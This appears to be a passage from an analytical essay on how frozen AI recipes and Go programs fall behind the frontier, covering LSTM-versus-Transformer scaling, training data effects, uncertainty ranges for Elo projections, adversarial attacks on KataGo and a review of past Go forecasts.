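The effect on a frozen recipe depends on when it was frozen. The LSTM's disadvantage was about 77 times at 2017 budgets and would have grown to at least 352 times by 2023 even if nobody had improved the Transformer in between. An LSTM recipe from 2016 would therefore fall behind much faster than a small test in 2017 would have suggested.

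A recipe from 2023 already includes the Transformer and the new rule, so it gets those benefits of scale too. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network handles each token. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, but relative to an ordinary Transformer it stays at about double. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a constant factor of two amounts to a lag of only about five months.

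An average rate from 2012 to 2023 could overstate how fast GPT-4's recipe falls behind, because some of the measured progress came from running the same Transformer at a larger scale. It could also understate that speed if developers have since found something else that works best in large models. Reasoning training may be an example. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that it would have been of little use in a model as small as GPT-2 but became important at around GPT-4's size. If growing scale doubled the newer recipe's advantage every year, on top of threefold annual progress, the combined rate would be sixfold a year and the lag would rise from 1.4 to 1.8 years.

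If a newer recipe makes better use of each increase in compute, there may be no limit to how long an older one takes to catch up. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes a similar point about image recognition, where early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to match today's.

### Doubts about these studies

The largest doubt about the work of Gundlach and colleagues is how far it extrapolates. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, they trained LSTMs with fewer than 10¹⁷ operations and Transformers with up to 10¹⁸, then extended the results to about 10²³. The benefit of a change might grow at a different rate in that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, since developers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs.

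Tom Davidson, who has written about how AI might speed up its own development, disputed the Chicago team's conclusion that finding such improvements takes large amounts of compute. He argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. If Josephson is right, a forecaster with a modest budget could miss much of a new recipe's advantage.

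*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large models but suggests a different reason. Researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. With less compute, they might have found more methods that help small models. A forecast that assumes slower compute growth should therefore not automatically cut software progress by the same proportion.

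The paper also gives a simple formula for the extreme case, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

While T is below A, the recipe has unused potential, and doubling the compute quadruples capability. Once T passes A, doubling the compute of a frozen recipe only doubles capability. The frontier can continue at the faster rate if its algorithms improve along with its compute. In this model, a frozen recipe could keep pace with the frontier for several years before falling behind, so its early results would poorly predict its later lag. The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real training runs.

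### The role of training data

Most estimates of software progress include gains from better training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues say their method can't separate these from gains due to better algorithms. As defined so far, a frozen recipe keeps its old data, so it misses both kinds of gain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from newer text with those from newer model recipes. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

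The two factors multiply to 44, but Patel and Han report a smaller joint gain of 1.57 times a year when both changed, or about 15 times over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of separate effects for the recipe and the text explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores, but that doesn't mean the savings in compute multiply.

These measurements are the closest so far to rerunning a frozen recipe with more compute. If progress were 1.57 times a year in the earlier example, the lag after three and a half years would be about nine months. If the old recipe also got the new text, progress would be only 1.24 times a year and the lag about five months.

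Both lags are probably too short for frontier models. The largest real training runs now use more than 10²⁶ operations, ten million times as many as in these experiments. Patel and Han think the main benefit of newer recipes was to make very large runs possible, because older ones tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Even at this small scale, their version of the GPT-3 recipe was unstable on one of the collections. The benefit of better text might shrink in larger models, which have more room for low-quality material.

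Old data can also run out. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens for each weight, that is enough for a network of 450 million weights, which takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. Using more compute would mean repeating the text or training a network too large for the data, and either would reduce the gain from each doubling of compute.

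Some newer data also depends on stronger models. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, although he sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more. According to a summary in Epoch AI's newsletter, part of the evidence is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of learning from another model, kept 97% of the larger BERT's ability and needed 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

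Like the KataGo network that learned from older networks' games, a model trained with a 2023 recipe on text from 2026 models would benefit from computing done by other models. A fair test of the whole recipe would use only data available in 2023. To test only the training method, a forecaster could use the same new data for both the old and new recipes.

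## Stating the uncertainty and scoring past forecasts

In the language model example, changing one input moved the lag by a year or more, and the Go and chess projections were similarly sensitive. A projection should therefore give a range. This Go example uses invented inputs. Suppose a program was the strongest in the world eight years ago, and since then:

- hardware has doubled every 18 to 30 months;
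- each doubling has added 40 to 100 Elo to the frozen program;
- the frontier has gained 100 to 300 Elo a year.

We treat each range as an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance that the true value is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

### From one estimate to a range

With the middle values (one hardware doubling every 24 months, 70 Elo per doubling and 200 Elo a year at the frontier), the frozen program gains 280 points from four doublings over eight years, while the frontier gains 1,600. The gap is 1,320 points, which is a lag of 6.6 years.

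The smallest gap combines the slowest frontier with the fastest hardware and the largest gain per doubling. The largest gap combines the opposite values:

8 × 100 − 5.33 × 100 ≈ 270

8 × 300 − 3.2 × 40 ≈ 2,270

The frozen program wins about one game in six against the frontier if the gap is 270 points, and about one in 470,000 if the gap is 2,270 points.

To find out which input matters most, we can vary one at a time and keep the others at their middle values.

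| Input varied | Gap in Elo | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier's yearly gain | 520 to 2,120 | 5.2 to 7.1 |
| Elo per doubling | 1,200 to 1,440 | 6.0 to 7.2 |
| Hardware doubling time | 1,230 to 1,380 | 6.1 to 6.9 |
| All three | 270 to 2,270 | 2.7 to 7.6 |

The frontier's rate accounts for most of the uncertainty in the gap. Playing thousands more games to measure the gain per doubling would barely narrow the range for the gap, but would narrow the range for the lag more. When all three inputs vary, the catch-up time ranges from 4 to 142 years.

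The last row exaggerates the uncertainty because it assumes that every input is at an extreme at once. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three fall in their least favourable tenth is one in 1,000. A better shortcut is to square the width of each range, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1,600² + 240² + 150²) ≈ 1,625

This gives a gap of about 510 to 2,130, centred on 1,320. The range is only slightly narrower than it would be if the inputs' extremes were combined, because one input accounts for most of the uncertainty. If three inputs contributed equally, combining their extremes would make the range about 73% too wide.

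The shortcut assumes that the errors are roughly bell-shaped and simply add up. A simulation doesn't need these assumptions. It draws a random value for each input, calculates the gap, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and reports the range left after removing the lowest and highest tenths of the results. It can also use a flattening curve for the frozen program, or draw the values of related inputs jointly.

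Some of these inputs are related, because the frontier also runs on new hardware. The 270-point gap requires hardware to improve as fast as possible while the frontier improves as slowly as possible. Hardware alone would then explain two-thirds of the frontier's progress, which is possible but unlikely. If the frozen program's gain from hardware has a correlation of 0.5 with the frontier's total gain, the range narrows to about 580 to 2,060. If both programs gain the same amount from the same hardware, that amount cancels out and the gap depends only on software.

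Measurement errors can also be correlated. If both rates come from self-play and are too high by the same factor, the gap is too large by that factor, but the lag is correct because the factor cancels.

### New methods and sudden spending

These ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the formula itself stops applying, as happened in Go when programmers adopted neural networks. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes Facebook's darkforest programs. An earlier network that chose moves without search had played at about 4 or 5 kyu, judging by its games against other programs. One of Facebook's networks held 3 dan on the KGS server without search, and a version with search reached 5 dan. According to Brundage, the version with search had gained two or three grades in a few months, when the long-run trend was about one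 grade a year.

A forecaster could add a chance of such a jump to the simulation. Go had two, Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks, in the two decades before AlphaGo. At that rate, the chance of at least one in eight years is about 55%. But two cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and the size of the next jump is even harder to estimate. A new method can only widen the gap, because the frozen program doesn't get it.

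Spending can also jump when a large organisation takes on a problem. Brundage mentions a gathering of game-AI experts, about a year before AlphaGo's first victory, who generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. But they could not have predicted when that would happen from a trend fitted to small teams. For this kind of change, two separate projections of the gap, one if small teams continue as before and another if a large company joins in, are more useful than a single projection with a wider range.

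### Opponents trained to beat one program

Elo ratings can also fail to measure a frozen program's strength. A single rating works only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones, but some weak opponents beat KataGo almost every time.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained these opponents, which they call adversaries. An adversary plays against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own side of the games. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It can query the network on any position but has no access to the weights. Training starts against early, weak versions of KataGo and moves on to stronger ones as the adversary begins to win.

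The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early and losing on points. A rule about when KataGo could pass blocked this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against the protected version, exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the whole group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

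This second adversary won 97.3% of its games against an unprotected KataGo that searched 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Under the Elo formula, that win rate puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, but it also lost to human amateurs, which puts it far below KataGo, so no set of ratings can fit both results.

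KataGo improved only slowly with more search. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo used a million visits per move and 72% when it used ten million. Over the roughly eleven doublings from 4,096 visits to ten million, KataGo's deficit fell from about 620 Elo to 160, or roughly 40 Elo per doubling. In the matches between KataGo networks described earlier, each doubling added more than 180 Elo, though the searches were much smaller.

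If each doubling of visits adds 40 Elo, KataGo would need 16 times the ten million visits tested to win half its games. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so 16 times as many would take more than 16 hours. These figures are rough because the tests with the largest searches had only 50 games each, and the ten-million-visit test ran 1,024 search threads, which weakens play for a given number of visits.

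### Why a frozen program is exposed

An opponent can practise against a frozen program as often as it likes. The adversary played about a million training games against KataGo, whose weights did not change, so any weakness it found remained. A program that kept learning might have fixed the weakness before the adversary could exploit it reliably.

People can use the same advantage. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and he also won after giving it nine handicap stones. Before a 2010 match between a human and a program, computer-go.info noted that the human could learn the program's weaknesses in training games, while the program would learn nothing from him.

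Better hardware lets the frozen program search more, but it also lets opponents make more attempts to beat it. Training the adversary took the equivalent of running one graphics chip of a 2017 design for about 2,200 days. After four doublings, the same job would take about 140 chip-days.

A projection based on ordinary matches estimates a frozen program's strength against opponents that have not prepared for it. Its strength against an opponent trained to beat it could be far lower and needs a separate test.

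### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with the ring attack under way as starting points for a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%. The original adversary was soon winning only a few games, all against KataGo with almost no search. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% at 100,000.

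In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks and two other defences. The first was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. The table compares how each version did against an adversary trained against it.

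| Program | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2024, with more of this training | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also trained one that instead got KataGo to give away two stones in a way that later brought a dead group back to life. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

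The value of extra search can vary greatly from one attack to another. Another new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. That is a swing of about 800 Elo over three doublings of visits, or roughly 270 per doubling, compared with about 40 for the undefended 2022 network. A test against one attacker therefore can't establish how much protection faster hardware would give a frozen program.

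Tseng and colleagues found that defending against an attack that doesn't change takes relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. A program in active development can therefore be trained against each attack as it appears, but even an old, well-known attack will keep working against a frozen program.

### How dated Go forecasts turned out

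Checking old forecasts shows which kinds of error forecasters made. The forecasts' scores depend partly on which of AlphaGo's victories counts, since these ran from October 2015 to May 2017. Unless a forecast concerned another event, the table uses the Lee Sedol match, which AlphaGo had won by 12 March 2016 (van de Wiel 2016, *Congratulations to AlphaGo*).

| Forecast | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
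| John Tromp, 1997: no program will beat him in a match before 2011 | Judgement, with a $1,000 bet | Correct |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, 2007: a computer will beat top players in about ten years | Judgement | About a year too late |
| Bob Hearn, 2008: MoGo will match an 8-dan professional in 32 years | Hardware growth alone | Untested for MoGo; 24 years too late for any program |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, 2011: programs will pass humans in four years | Trend in program strength | About a year too early |
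| Forum poll, 2011: half of voters expect 6 dan on KGS in six to twelve months | Votes | Correct |
| Forum poll, 2012: most voters expect 7 dan on KGS within two years | Votes | About two years too early |
| Rémi Coulom, 2014: a computer will win without a handicap in perhaps ten years | Judgement | About eight years too late |
| Miles Brundage, 2016: AlphaGo could reach about 3,500 Elo with more thinking time | Hardware curve | Plausible, but untested |

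Hearn's calculation left out new software, which he thought might save a decade. Even with that decade subtracted, a forecast for any program would have given a date 14 years too late.

Yamashita's forecast looks much better, but part of its success was luck. The day before the Lee match, Brundage, who reports the forecast, called it one year off, so he was already assuming that AlphaGo would win. He adds that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2015, because of the slowdown on KGS. The trend left out both the slowdown and the large project that made up for it.

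The two forum polls show how unreliable the same trend could be over just a few years. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 15 of 30 voters expected a program to hold 6 dan in six to twelve months. In *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) reported in March that Zen had reached that rank. That account played fast games, which suit programs, and a slower version of Zen had reached 5 dan about half a year after the fast one. Judged by the slower version, the voters may have been too optimistic.

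In the next poll, 22 of 27 voters expected 7 dan within two years. One participant extended the trend and got September 2012 for a slow-playing version. Another thought even two years would mean a major slowdown. Zen reached 7 dan in January 2016, nearly four years after the poll. Nobody had voted for the correct answer, between three and five years.

Coulom knew his own program's weaknesses well, but he said he didn't like making predictions, so it would be unfair to treat his ten years as a careful estimate. Others made similar guesses. In *Provocative Question*, a forum thread Althofer started in March 2012, one participant expected a program to beat a professional in an even game in about ten years, which was more than six years too late. None of these guesses came with a calculation. Not all experts agreed with them. In early 2015, Michael Bowling, who led the work that essentially solved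 a form of poker, told Brundage that superhuman Go would take at most five years.

A forecast can also get the date right for the wrong reason. Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role in beating the best players, but AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search. A participant in Althofer's thread argued that professional strength would need a new approach, because programs had no good way to evaluate positions. Neural networks later provided a good way to do so, but the participant had given no date.

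### Tromp's bet and Brundage's curve

Tromp won his bet in December 2010 by beating The Many Faces of Go in all four games, according to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. But the match did not test computer Go at its strongest. Zen was probably the stronger program, and its author did not enter it. The computer's side also had to use a machine in the room for the first two rounds, though it could connect to a remote one for the rest. Tromp had improved by two grades, from 1 kyu when he made the bet to European 2 dan by the time of the match. If programs gain one grade a year, that gave him about two more years before they caught up.

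*Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012) reports that Tromp lost a rematch against Zen three games to one in January 2012. The American Go E-Journal listed the games under Zen19N, the account that yoyoma calls Zen's weakest. If Zen had played in 2010, Tromp might have lost the bet.

Forum members did fairly well at predicting the matches themselves. In *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), 24 of 39 picked Zen. These questions were easier because the voters knew the players and each match was only days or weeks away.

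Brundage extended AlphaGo's hardware curve from two seconds per move to about five minutes, a 150-fold increase in thinking time, or 7.2 doublings. He projected a rating of about 3,500, up from the largest cluster's 3,168. That implies 46 Elo per doubling, slightly less than the 54 AlphaGo had gained per doubling of hardware. He assumed the returns would continue at higher levels and expected better software to add to them.

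Even if DeepMind had left the program unchanged, the five games against Lee would have been a weak test of the estimate. When two players are equally strong, each has a 19% chance of winning at least four of five games, so AlphaGo's 4–1 win is consistent with it being as strong as Lee or hundreds of points stronger.

### Can these cases rank the methods?

These forecasts are too few to show which method works best. Several of them were about the same event, so they aren't independent tests. If DeepMind had started its project four years later, Yamashita's forecast could have been about five years too early, and Coulom's only about four years too late. The forecasts also covered periods ranging from less than a year to 32 years.

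The sample isn't random either. Brundage mentions Coulom and Yamashita because they illustrate his argument that simple models tend to beat expert intuition. He also cites other forecasting research, which supports the argument better than these examples do. People may have forgotten many other Go forecasts, good and bad, including trend lines that missed by a decade.

The cases show how each approach can fail. A calculation based on hardware alone misses new software, as Hearn's did. A recent trend can stall, as one did after the 2012 poll. An expert who knows the current method's limits may not expect another method to replace it. Comparing the approaches properly would require many forecasts of different events, each made in advance with a probability.

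None of these forecasts tests a complete projection for a frozen program. Hearn's came closest, but no one has checked it. The others concern new programs or, in Brundage's case, a program that its developers were still improving.
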